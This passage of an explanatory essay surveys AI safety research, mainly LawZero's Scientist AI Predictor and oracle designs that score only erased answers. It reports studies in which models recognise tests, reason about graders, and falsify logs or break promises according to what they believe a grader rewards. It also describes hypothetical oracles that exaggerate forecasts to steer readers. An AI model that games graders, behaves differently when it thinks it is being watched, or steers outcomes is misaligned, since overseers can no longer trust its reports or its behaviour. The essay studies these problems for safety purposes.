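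Ordinary learners trained by gradient methods almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the loss and reward were unchanged. The selection step compared learners on results that their earlier choices had helped to produce, so it favoured learners whose earlier choices had improved their later results.

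Q-learning, a simpler method that estimates the value of each choice from past rewards, also failed. The researchers again set it to ignore future rewards, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous choice, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation and received a reward of 0, while defection mostly followed defection and received −0.5. This kept its estimates for the two choices close together, even though defecting gives a higher reward in every round.

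The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the later benefit of its actions goes to another learner. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

They also simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them and leave if they dislike it. They ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with population-based training, using 20 recommenders and a selection step every ten rounds. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred rounds. At equal accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training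 above 60% accuracy and less below it. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

These results are from toy systems, and the researchers designed every environment so that the system could shift the data, but they refute the assumption that a short-sighted reward is enough to produce short-sighted behaviour. An oracle's operators could make the same mistake without noticing. Suppose they train several oracles on erased answers only and keep the one with the best average score for the year. An honest oracle averages 0.79. Another exaggerates each risk by 0.1, which lowers its score by 0.01 per scored answer, but the exaggeration frightens its readers into asking about safer banks, where an honest forecast would average 0.91. The second oracle therefore averages 0.90, and the operators keep it.

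The Q-learning result suggests a problem that can arise without selection. An erasure hides the current forecast but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. If an oracle habitually publishes high forecasts and depositors stay nervous for months, banks will fail more often even in months when the forecast is erased, and high forecasts will earn good scores. The oracle could develop this habit without aiming to. Longer gaps between published and erased forecasts would weaken the effect.

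### Telling scored answers from read ones

If a system could tell which of its answers would be scored, it could answer those honestly and the rest in any way at all. Recent language models show some ability to recognise when they are being tested or graded. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the company's o3 model during reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities. They used tests of misbehaviour from earlier work with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception. During training, the share of responses in which the model's written reasoning identified such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tests of this kind. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero, but broader reasoning about graders and oversight increased on both kinds of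 test.

A model may recognise more than its written reasoning shows. In one test that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7% between the end of this training and the model's release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The OpenAI researchers do not yet know whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or merely stopped writing down its other reasons.

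Other developers report similar signs. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of its long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, even when the prompt did not mention one. The rate stayed roughly constant during training, and in alignment-related tasks it was about 5% at the end. Anthropic also says that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

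These findings do not show that an oracle could tell which answers an erasure will hide. The models recognised tests because their content differs from that of ordinary work. With random erasure, the same questions lead to both scored and unscored answers, and the draw comes after the answer, so nothing in the question indicates whether the answer will be scored. The findings matter much more if operators train an oracle with erasures for a year and then release it without them. The oracle might learn from the date or a news report that the erasures have stopped, and its honesty during training would then be weak evidence of how it behaves after release. This is a good reason to continue the erasures as long as the oracle is in use.

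A system's behaviour can also depend on what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. They then measured how far the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference. At successive stages of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, this difference tended to grow, while the differences between other authorities stayed near zero. In later tests of honesty, how readily the late-stage model broke a promise or falsified a report depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded.

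This result is worrying for most purposes, but the erasure proof requires a system that pursues its reward. Such a system is safe only if it is right about what earns the reward. The oracle might suspect that the operators secretly score the forecasts they read, since people naturally check published forecasts against events. Forecasting certain failure lowers the oracle's expected reward by 0.0049 at a 1% erasure rate. But if the operators do score what they read, that forecast earns 1.00 instead of 0.79 in the other 99% of episodes. It becomes the better answer once the oracle puts the chance of such scoring above about 2.4%. Safety therefore requires the oracle to believe the operators' promise not to reward published answers, as well as the operators to keep it.

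Training can also leave traces inside the network. Some engineers use dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero during training and is switched off afterwards. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero (2026) tested whether eight language models could detect dropout or noise, meaning small random amounts added to the same values. They disturbed the network's processing of one of two sentences and asked the model which one. All eight models reached at least about 80% accuracy, and most reached 100%. When given a single undisturbed sentence, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings that left the models able to answer simple questions, most reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time.

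Telling the two kinds of disturbance apart was much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, improved on both kinds as the disturbance grew stronger, and even their accuracy depended heavily on how the options were worded. Qwen3-32B correctly identified added noise in up to 86.7% of cases when the options were "masking" and "jitter", but in only 14.5% when they were "dropout" and "noise", because it nearly always chose "dropout".

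A network that behaves differently with dropout on and off could undermine an erasure scheme even if the draw is random. Suppose an oracle answers with dropout off, the draw hides the answer, and a month later the engineers run the question through the network again with dropout on to calculate the adjustment. They are then training the answers the network gives with dropout on. If the network could detect dropout, it might learn to be accurate when dropout is on and behave differently when it is off. The scorer's marks for the original answers would reveal the discrepancy if someone compared them with the results in training.

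Fornasiere and colleagues asked the models about the disturbance directly, but did not test whether any model changes its behaviour in this way. They note that many recent language models are trained without dropout. An oracle's engineers could avoid the problem by also training without it, or by leaving it on for every answer, including the ones people read.

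## The Scientist AI Predictor and its indifference to consequences

LawZero's Scientist AI Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training does not reward it for any outcome, even one that occurs when nobody reads its answer. Bengio and colleagues want training to move each probability towards the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. They attribute the hidden goals of today's language models to imitating people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and to being rewarded for answers that people like. The design aims to avoid both. Training also starts from a randomly initialized network instead of an existing language model, because the design's guarantees assume that all the training data carry special labels.

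### One sentence in the pipeline

Suppose a website quotes the chairman of a bank called Northbank as saying that the bank has enough cash for the year. An ordinary language model learns to continue text like this. The Predictor's data would instead contain a record that the chairman made this claim, with the source and the date. The record is true even if the chairman was lying. Bengio and colleagues call such a claim a communication act, and the labelling process contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts, and everything else is treated as a communication act by default.

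Whether Northbank has enough cash is now a latent variable, one that the data do not show directly. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the chairman's claim. One must be that the claim is true, and the Explainer may add others, such as that he wants to reassure depositors. The Predictor then gives each statement a probability. It can answer a question in a single pass through the network, or average its answers over several sets of proposed explanations.

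Suppose the rest of the data give Northbank a 0.7 chance of having enough cash. The chairman would make his claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false, since few chairmen announce a shortage. The updated probability is

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.71.

The claim therefore provides almost no evidence. If an independent auditor had a 0.9 probability of making the same claim when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, the auditor's word alone would raise the probability that it is true from 0.7 to about 0.95. A thousand websites that copy the chairman's claim without checking it would leave the probability at 0.71. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Scientist AI*, using the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat those claims, while the Predictor would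 mainly learn from the labelled data about the people who write them.

Users can then ask whether Northbank has enough cash, or what its chairman would say about it, and the two questions have different answers. The labels might also keep the Predictor from copying bad behaviour. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way. Labels prevent this only if the network learns to treat the two kinds of statement differently.

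### What a released answer can change

Each answer the system might release is a variable in its causal model, and training includes questions such as "How likely is Northbank to fail given do(released answer = 0.9)?"

Setting the answer, unlike observing it, provides no evidence about the bank's past. It can change the probability of a run next week, but not the probability that the bank lost money last month. Two rules enforce this. First, no causal model may treat a released answer as a cause of anything in the training data. Second, if an intervention on an answer is added to a question, it may change the Predictor's probabilities only for future variables.

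The Predictor must also not learn to use its influence. Bengio and colleagues therefore ban training signals about the consequences of its answers, including those it only foresees. At the run-prone bank, for example, training can correct the Predictor's estimate of what would follow either self-consistent forecast, but it must not favour 0.95 over 0.2 on the ground that a nearly certain failure is easier to predict.

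One way to build this into the training objective J, the loss that training reduces, is to split it in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

The first part fits the Predictor's account of the past to the data Dₙ, and the second extends that account to the future. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds beliefs about the past fixed in the second part. Training therefore cannot change the network's account of last month's losses to make next week easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this construction meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

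If a released forecast causes a run, engineers may record the run in a larger dataset for a later round of training, but they must not use it to choose between versions of the current Predictor. This restriction rules out the kind of selection that rewarded the exaggerating oracle in the previous section. The rule may be hard to keep, since performance in use is normally a good reason to prefer one version of a product to another.

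The effects of releasing an answer are also hard to predict accurately. The design assumes that every future variable follows the same causal mechanism as some past one. No earlier bank run began with a forecast from a trusted AI, so the Predictor would have to extrapolate from runs that followed rumours or analysts' reports. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

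### Relabelling the future

The ban on training signals is a rule for engineers. Bengio and colleagues also define a mathematical property, consequence-invariance, which a Predictor's answers either have or lack. The definition uses relabellings of possible worlds. A relabelling σ matches every possible world with exactly one counterpart. A world and its counterpart must have the same past, and the prior must give every event the same probability as the relabelled event. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question it can take,

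Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

For example, suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow whether inspectors visit Northbank's east or west branch first. One relabelling swaps heads with tails, and the consequences of each. An invariant Predictor must give the two branches the same probability of coming first. If it gave the east branch 0.6 and the west 0.4, it would assign different probabilities to two futures that are equally likely under the prior.

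A relabelling usually cannot swap failure and survival, because they are rarely equally likely, but it can still rearrange the underlying random outcomes. Suppose Northbank fails if a random number from 1 to 10 is 1, 2 or 3. A relabelling can swap these numbers with 4, 5 and 6, so an invariant Predictor must assign failure the same probability as drawing a 4, 5 or 6.

The proof that the exact posterior has this property is short. By definition,

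Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ).

The data Dₙ belong to the past, which σ leaves unchanged, so we can replace Dₙ with σDₙ. The top and bottom of the fraction are now the probabilities of relabelled events. The prior gives these the same probabilities as the original events, so the fraction equals

P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

This proof works for any prior, including a badly biased one. If the prior makes Northbank's failure 90% likely without evidence, an answer of 0.9 can be invariant. A system that answers 0.5 to every question is invariant too. Invariance makes a Predictor neutral only between futures that the prior already treats alike, and it does not make the answers accurate.

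A network that is still learning will almost certainly lack the property, because it makes lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process to be invariant under relabelling. The objective must give a Predictor and its relabelled version the same loss, and an update from one Predictor to another must be as likely as the corresponding update between their relabelled versions. Designers can meet the first condition by asking every question as often as its relabelled counterpart and scoring both answers against the posterior in the same way. The second condition looks much harder for a neural network to meet. Networks generalise from similar inputs, and nothing ensures that sentences about rising prices resemble the rest of the data in the same way as sentences about falling prices. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and say they may eventually want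 to relax it.

They also argue that an objective that rewards particular outcomes cannot be invariant. Suppose two equally accurate Predictors are relabelled versions of each other, one tending to bring about A and the other B, and the prior treats A and B alike. An objective that rewards A gives the two Predictors different losses, while an invariant objective gives them the same loss. This argument covers a standard way of violating the ban on training signals, but the exact relation between the ban and the formal property is still open.

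### The random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with the earlier example of a value that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. A hidden random number between 0 and 1 decides each move. The value rises if this number is at most the released forecast of a rise. Forecasts below ¼ count as ¼, and those above ¾ count as ¾. Any forecast between these limits is accurate.

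Now relabel the future by replacing each random number η with 1 − η and each released forecast q with 1 − q. Every rise becomes a fall, and a value of z becomes −z. This relabelling preserves the prior if the prior treats all possible released forecasts as equally likely. An invariant Predictor must then satisfy

Q(up | z) = Q(down | −z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

Let b(z) = Q(up | z) − ½ be the Predictor's push at z. The equation means that b(−z) = −b(z), so the push at −5 must be the opposite of the push at 5, and there can be no push at 0. The table compares four forecasting methods, each of which pushes either as hard as the limits allow or not at all.

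| Forecasts | Push at 5 | Push at −5 | Invariant? | Chance that the value is between 8 and 12 after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 0 | Yes | 7% |
| Towards 10 from everywhere | +¼ | +¼ | No | 96% |
| Towards 0 from everywhere | −¼ | +¼ | Yes | 0.02% |
| Towards 10 from above 0, towards −10 from below | +¼ | −¼ | Yes | 48% |

Invariance rules out the second row, in which the Predictor steers from any value towards a target of its choice. It allows the third row because the relabelling leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If 0 were the harmful outcome, invariance would not protect against a Predictor that steered towards it.

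The fourth row is also worrying because the Predictor pushes equally towards 10 and −10, which makes 10 almost seven times as likely as it would be without steering. Invariance limits the chance of ending near 10 to one half, because the value must be equally likely to end near −10. If an outcome had K equally likely and mutually exclusive versions, each could have a probability of at most 1/K. Bengio and colleagues say the protection grows with the number of such counterparts the Predictor's language can express, but they do not analyse how many a real harm would have. For example, it is hard to say in ordinary language what the counterpart of an AI seizing a power grid would be.

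In a second example, the value moves around a ring of K positions from a starting point drawn at random after the Predictor's release. A relabelling can shift the draw by any number of places, so an invariant Predictor must give the same forecast at every position. It could still push the value clockwise at every step, but not make it settle at a chosen place. This result doesn't depend on the prior over released forecasts, because the relabelling changes only the random draw.

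The first example depends on that prior. If the prior assigned probability 1 to the system releasing the forecasts that steer towards 10, the mirror relabelling would no longer preserve the prior. The exact posterior would then predict the steering and still count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior.

The property is also hard to test from outside. An auditor would have to find a relabelling that preserves the prior and the logic of the whole world, then find two matching questions that the Predictor answers differently. Bengio and colleagues therefore offer it as a specification rather than a practical test.

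### What the accuracy argument assumes

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for most questions about the world. The case for accuracy therefore depends on how closely a network can approximate the posterior and on whether it interprets the questions as people do.

| Claim | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved | Follows from the definitions, for any prior |
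| Overconfident answers become rare | Proved if training converges | Follows from convergence in a few lines |
| Training converges on the posterior for the questions people ask | Assumed | The posterior is the only answer with zero loss |
| The network learns what sentences mean | Assumed | Existing language models handle language well |
| Factual explanations dominate the posterior | Assumed | One fact can explain many claims |
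| At least one causal model under consideration is correct | Required | Programs of unlimited length can express any known scientific theory |
| Software can label the data correctly | Required | The paper sets requirements but gives no finished algorithm |

The second row is a result about what Bengio and colleagues call epistemic caution. At a level of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. Every such failure is an error of more than 0.05, and errors of that size become rare if training converges. The result depends almost entirely on that assumption. The failures are also rare only among the questions that users are expected to ask, so a person or another AI could still search for the exceptions.

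The assumption about factual explanations is reasonable for a statement such as "this compound is toxic". The compound's toxicity could explain laboratory results, patients' complaints and warnings in several languages, while a model built only from people's claims would need a separate explanation for each. The argument is weaker in fields with few measurements, where sources mostly copy one another.

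A labelling error could be very damaging. If the software recorded the Northbank chairman's claim as a measured fact, the claim's probability would rise from 0.71 to 1, and no later evidence could lower it unless somebody corrected the record. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking for suspicious records and having the system abstain more often when its data are doubtful.

The argument for the Predictor's accuracy does not extend to moral truth. It covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and the data can record that somebody called an act wrong without settling whether it was.

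### Eliciting what the Predictor knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report what it has learned about things its training examples do not show. The danger here is that "X is true" might come to mean "well-informed people would say X". The two meanings give the same answer wherever well-informed people are right, but they differ where the system has learned more than people know, which is where its answers would be most valuable.

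Requiring the Explainer to include "X is true" forces the network to assign that statement a probability, but does not determine what meaning the network learns for it. Bengio and colleagues reply that a factual statement has to fit with measurements, translations, implications and contradictions across the whole dataset, and that a wrong meaning would explain the data less well. Measurements that contradict expert opinion help to separate "X is true" from "experts believe X". This is an advantage over learning from opinions alone, but only in fields that have such measurements.

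Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers, though it might answer "unknown" about things it could work out. He considers this sufficient for safety because operators can refuse any action that the Predictor does not confidently classify as safe.

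Questions about future harm seldom have a certain answer, so Bengio would rephrase them as questions about probability, such as whether the posterior probability that an action will cause harm is below 1%. That question has a definite yes-or-no answer, so a confident response can be right or wrong, just as it can for a mathematical question.

All of this assumes that the words keep their intended meaning. When a listener asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this assumption and suggested testing whether the system's meanings match those of an ordinary language model. Such tests could detect obvious drift, but they would be much less useful against the drift described above, because an ordinary language model is trained on what people say.

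In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also accept that the network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words. If a hidden goal were among them, they expect it either to appear in the Explainer's statements or to require many coordinated errors, which they argue are unlikely to arise by chance. A goal that appears in the statements can be detected only if the explanations reflect what the network is really doing. The claim about coordinated errors is part of the argument for the harm bound.

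### Other objections

Another listener pointed out that an attacker who knew how the labelling worked could plant false text for the system to learn from. Bengio replied that such text would enter the data as a claim from a particular website, which the Predictor need not treat as true. The Predictor would likewise treat an instruction hidden in a web page as a record of what somebody wrote, not as a command. This is a good defence against crude attacks, but it depends on the labelling software. The 2026 paper does not rule out attacks on that software or systematic manipulation of the data.

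The Predictor may also have to weigh causal models without running experiments. If it considers the two models in the earlier example of the wrong arrow equally likely, its answer for a troubled month will be 0.3, which is halfway between their answers of 0.5 and 0.1 and which neither model gives. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this kind of averaging. Their system has no drive to resolve the uncertainty, and they regard that as a safety feature. The Predictor may learn from experiments that other people have already run, and the Scaffold may gather more information under audited rules. But if the data contain no suitable experiment, the Predictor can be honest and still give a wrong answer.

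A further worry is that the posterior itself might assign high probability to a causal model in which a malicious agent produced the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting such an agent is different from being one. If this model came to dominate, they expect the Explainer's statements to reveal it and the Predictor's estimates of harm to rise, which would make the system more cautious. This reply applies to the exact posterior, but a trained network could depart from it exactly where the agent's plans would have shown up.

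A program could also easily turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then taking the best one. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes interviews about global problems, raised this criticism, Bengio agreed that it could be done and said he wanted to build such agents himself. He thinks the main danger is a clever planner that searches for actions the Predictor misjudges. If the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a planner that tries a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass.

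Bengio proposes that the system estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is and reject questions where reliability is low. This would not catch errors the system was confident about. He says that similar mathematics can give an agent the same guarantees, but the 2026 paper excludes agents built on the Predictor from its safety argument.

### Tests so far

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team proposes experiments to test those assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million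 backing from Canada and Germany*, the organisation has since secured 300 million Canadian dollars for the next phase of its work. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development.

Several proposed tests concern meaning. Researchers could ask the predictor about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the answers differ where they should. They could also check whether answers stay the same after paraphrase or translation, and whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled data could provide some early evidence, although their safety argument would not apply to that model.

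Consequence-invariance is harder to test in the real world than in the random walk, where the relabellings are known. Researchers could start by training a small Predictor on the walk and comparing the pushes at 5 and −5. Opposite pushes would be consistent with the property, while an upward push at both points would violate it.

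## Withholding risky answers and bounding the remaining harm

An honest answer can still cause harm when someone reads it, so LawZero's design places a guardrail between the Predictor and its readers. The guardrail must estimate the harm from an answer before anyone sees it. This is hard when several theories fit the data but predict different levels of harm.

### The most alarming plausible theory

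*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the right expert is in the minority. If the committee acts only when every member expects little harm, then the right expert expects little harm too. Some theories are more credible than others, so the rule also accounts for each theory's posterior probability.

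Suppose an oracle's operators are deciding whether to publish a forecast, and the harm they want to avoid is a bank run.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a run if they publish | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors ignore forecasts | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| A few depositors react | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Most depositors panic | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.080 |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of 0.116, the sum of the last column. The cautious rule instead uses the estimate of 0.8 from the theory with the largest product.

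With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. Write w(τ) for the posterior of theory τ and h(τ) for the chance of harm under it. Let τ* be the true theory and τ′ the one with the largest product. Once τ* has the largest posterior,

w(τ*) · h(τ′) ≥ w(τ′) · h(τ′) ≥ w(τ*) · h(τ*).

The first step holds because no theory has a larger posterior than τ*, and the second because no theory has a larger product than τ′. Dividing by w(τ*) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*).

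The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories can be listed and are all different, and that the true one has a prior above zero. The true theory's posterior then tends to 1, so the bound holds from some point onwards, but the theorem gives operators no way to identify that point. Before then, the bound can be far too low. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.95 and gives a 0.1 chance of a run, while the other has a posterior of 0.05 and gives a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each posterior by the corresponding chance gives 0.095 and 0.045, so the rule gives a risk of 0.1 even if the second theory is true.

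Independence is also unrealistic for an oracle, since this month's forecast may affect next month's depositors. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. This holds because 1 divided by that posterior never rises on average. They compare this quantity to a share price that offers no expected profit. If the price had more than a δ chance of multiplying by 1/δ, an investor could profit on average by buying now and selling if it reached that level.

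The second rule ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it, then reports the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule always keeps the true theory, so the reported risk is never below the true one.

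In the table, setting α = 0.2 drops the panic theory, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1, and the reported risk is 0.1. Setting α = 0.05 keeps the theory, and the reported risk is 0.8. Setting α correctly requires the prior of the true theory, which the operators don't know. If that prior were 0.01 and they accepted a 5% chance of failure, α would have to be below 0.0005.

Realistic priors could be far smaller. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests a prior that halves with each extra bit in a theory's description. A true theory 100 bits long would then have a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³². Data can push many wrong theories below even this level, but not a theory that agrees with the true one about everything observed so far and differs only in predicting disaster next time. If such a theory is simple enough to start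 with a reasonable prior, the system may keep refusing harmless requests however much it learns. Bengio and colleagues list finding a limit on this overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### The price of caution in an experiment

They tested both rules on an agent that repeatedly chooses one of ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has a known list of ten binary features, and a hidden list of ten binary digits determines which features pay. An arm's reward is the number of its features that pay, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 turns.

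A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, the researchers compared the two cautious rules with a guardrail that averaged over the theories and one that was given the hidden list. With α close to 0, the second cautious rule blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died and earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like the guardrail that averaged, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first rule was about as restrictive as the second with a low α, although its assumptions did not hold here.

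The 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists are equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. With a large α, the rule overestimated the risk of most arms but usually underestimated it for arms with a true 0.5 chance of exploding. A high overall rate of overestimates therefore didn't show that the rule caught the dangerous arms.

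With a threshold of 0.1, many agents died even under the guardrail that used the true probability of an explosion. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of an explosion (1 − 0.9²⁵).

This experiment had so few theories that a computer could check them all. For the real world, a neural network would have to propose the theories. Bengio distinguishes three errors it could make. Slightly wrong probabilities call for a wider margin, and a spurious theory usually makes the system too cautious. A missing theory is the serious danger, because it may be the only one that predicts the harm. If the network gives that theory almost no probability, it will almost never propose it. He suggests searching more widely than the network's probabilities would suggest and including every theory in the human literature, so that the system would miss only theories that people have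 missed too.

Another problem is that ordinary data on harm can't distinguish harm from recorded harm. Suppose a camera records injuries in a factory. One theory is that the data measure injuries, and another is that they measure recorded injuries. Both make the same predictions while the camera works, so no amount of data from that period can favour the first. If somebody covers the camera, the data begin to favour the second. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay on the list until then. If covering the camera is also harmful under the first theory, the system can refuse to take part in the first act of tampering, before the record becomes misleading.

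### Comparing release with silence

The guardrail in the 2026 paper asks how much an answer would add to the risk. Let H be a harm that the designers have described, such as an AI copying itself to a server beyond its operators' control. The Predictor Q estimates the probability of H twice, once if the system releases answer q and once if it withholds it, with c standing for the context. The guardrail calculates

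rise = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold)),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It counts a negative result as zero, and withholds the answer if the rise is at least a threshold α. (This α is unrelated to the fraction in the previous rule.)

Suppose H has a probability of 0.002 if the system releases the answer and 0.001 if it doesn't. The odds roughly double, so the log-odds rise by about ln 2, or 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail withholds the answer.

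| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | Release |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.41 | Release |

The formula allows smaller increases in probability for rare harms than for likely ones. It blocks an answer that adds a one-in-a-million chance of harm but allows one that adds a one-in-ten chance. Before taking logarithms, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a fixed minimum with that minimum. If the minimum were one in 100,000, the second row would show no rise, and the guardrail would release the answer.

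The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of withholding the answer, and this comparison makes sense only when withholding is safe. Suppose depositors take a missing forecast as bad news, and the chance of a bank run is 0.4 if the system withholds the forecast and 0.5 if it releases it. The log-odds of a run rise by only 0.41, so the guardrail releases the forecast despite the 0.5 chance of a run. The researchers accept that settings where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis.

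This guardrail is also less cautious than the 2024 rules, because it uses the Predictor's overall probability instead of the most alarming plausible theory. Suppose the Predictor assigns probability 0.999 to the theory that depositors ignore forecasts and 0.001 to the panic theory, and the chance of a run without a forecast is 0.01. With the forecast, its overall estimate is 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0108, which is only about 8% higher, so the guardrail releases the forecast. The second 2024 rule, with α at 0.001 or less, would give a risk of 0.8. The newer guardrail will block fewer harmless answers, but it offers no special protection if the unlikely theory is true.

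### Many small rises

A threshold on each answer does not limit the combined risk of many answers. Suppose the probability of H starts at 0.001 and each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.49, just under the threshold, so the guardrail correctly applies its rule and releases every answer. After 10 answers, the log-odds have risen by 4.9, which multiplies the odds by about 134 and brings the probability to 12%. After 20 answers, the probability is 95%.

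The 2026 paper therefore sets a second threshold, A_safe, for how much the whole sequence of answers may raise the log-odds of H. The rise is measured by comparing the guarded system operating as planned with a system that never answers anything. The paper's safety case depends on the further assumption that this rise stays within A_safe if the Predictor is the exact posterior, which is its training target. If that assumption is false, the target is itself dangerous, and better training brings the Predictor closer to it.

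A budget would be a simple way to meet the condition. If A_safe is 1 and the system will release at most 1,000 answers, each answer could use 0.001. At a starting probability of 0.001, the guardrail would then have to detect a rise to 0.001001, a difference that would be hard for a neural network to estimate. The budget also works only if the rises from individual answers add up to at least the rise from all the answers together. Two customers might each obtain half of a dangerous recipe, and a guardrail that considers only the current conversation might find little risk in either half. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment must establish how the separate rises combine. They leave running budgets and changing thresholds to later work.

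### The theorem about training

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a harmful answer can pass if its estimate is too low. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe over the whole sequence, as calculated with the exact posterior.

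The theorem sorts Predictors into bands of similar training loss and uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the share of dangerous Predictors in the worst band, when the networks have random initial settings and no training.
- C_bad is a limit on how much training can increase that share. At every step and in every band, the dangerous share must be at most C_bad times what it was in the same band before training.

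The conclusion is that, at any step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To prove this, split the probability by band:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band).

By the definition of C_bad, the last factor is at most C_bad times the band's initial dangerous share, and that share is at most R_shell. Each term is therefore at most P(band) × C_bad × R_shell. Since the band probabilities add up to 1, the sum of the terms is at most C_bad × R_shell.

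If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million, which would be a very useful guarantee. If C_bad is ten billion, the theorem's upper bound on that probability is 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

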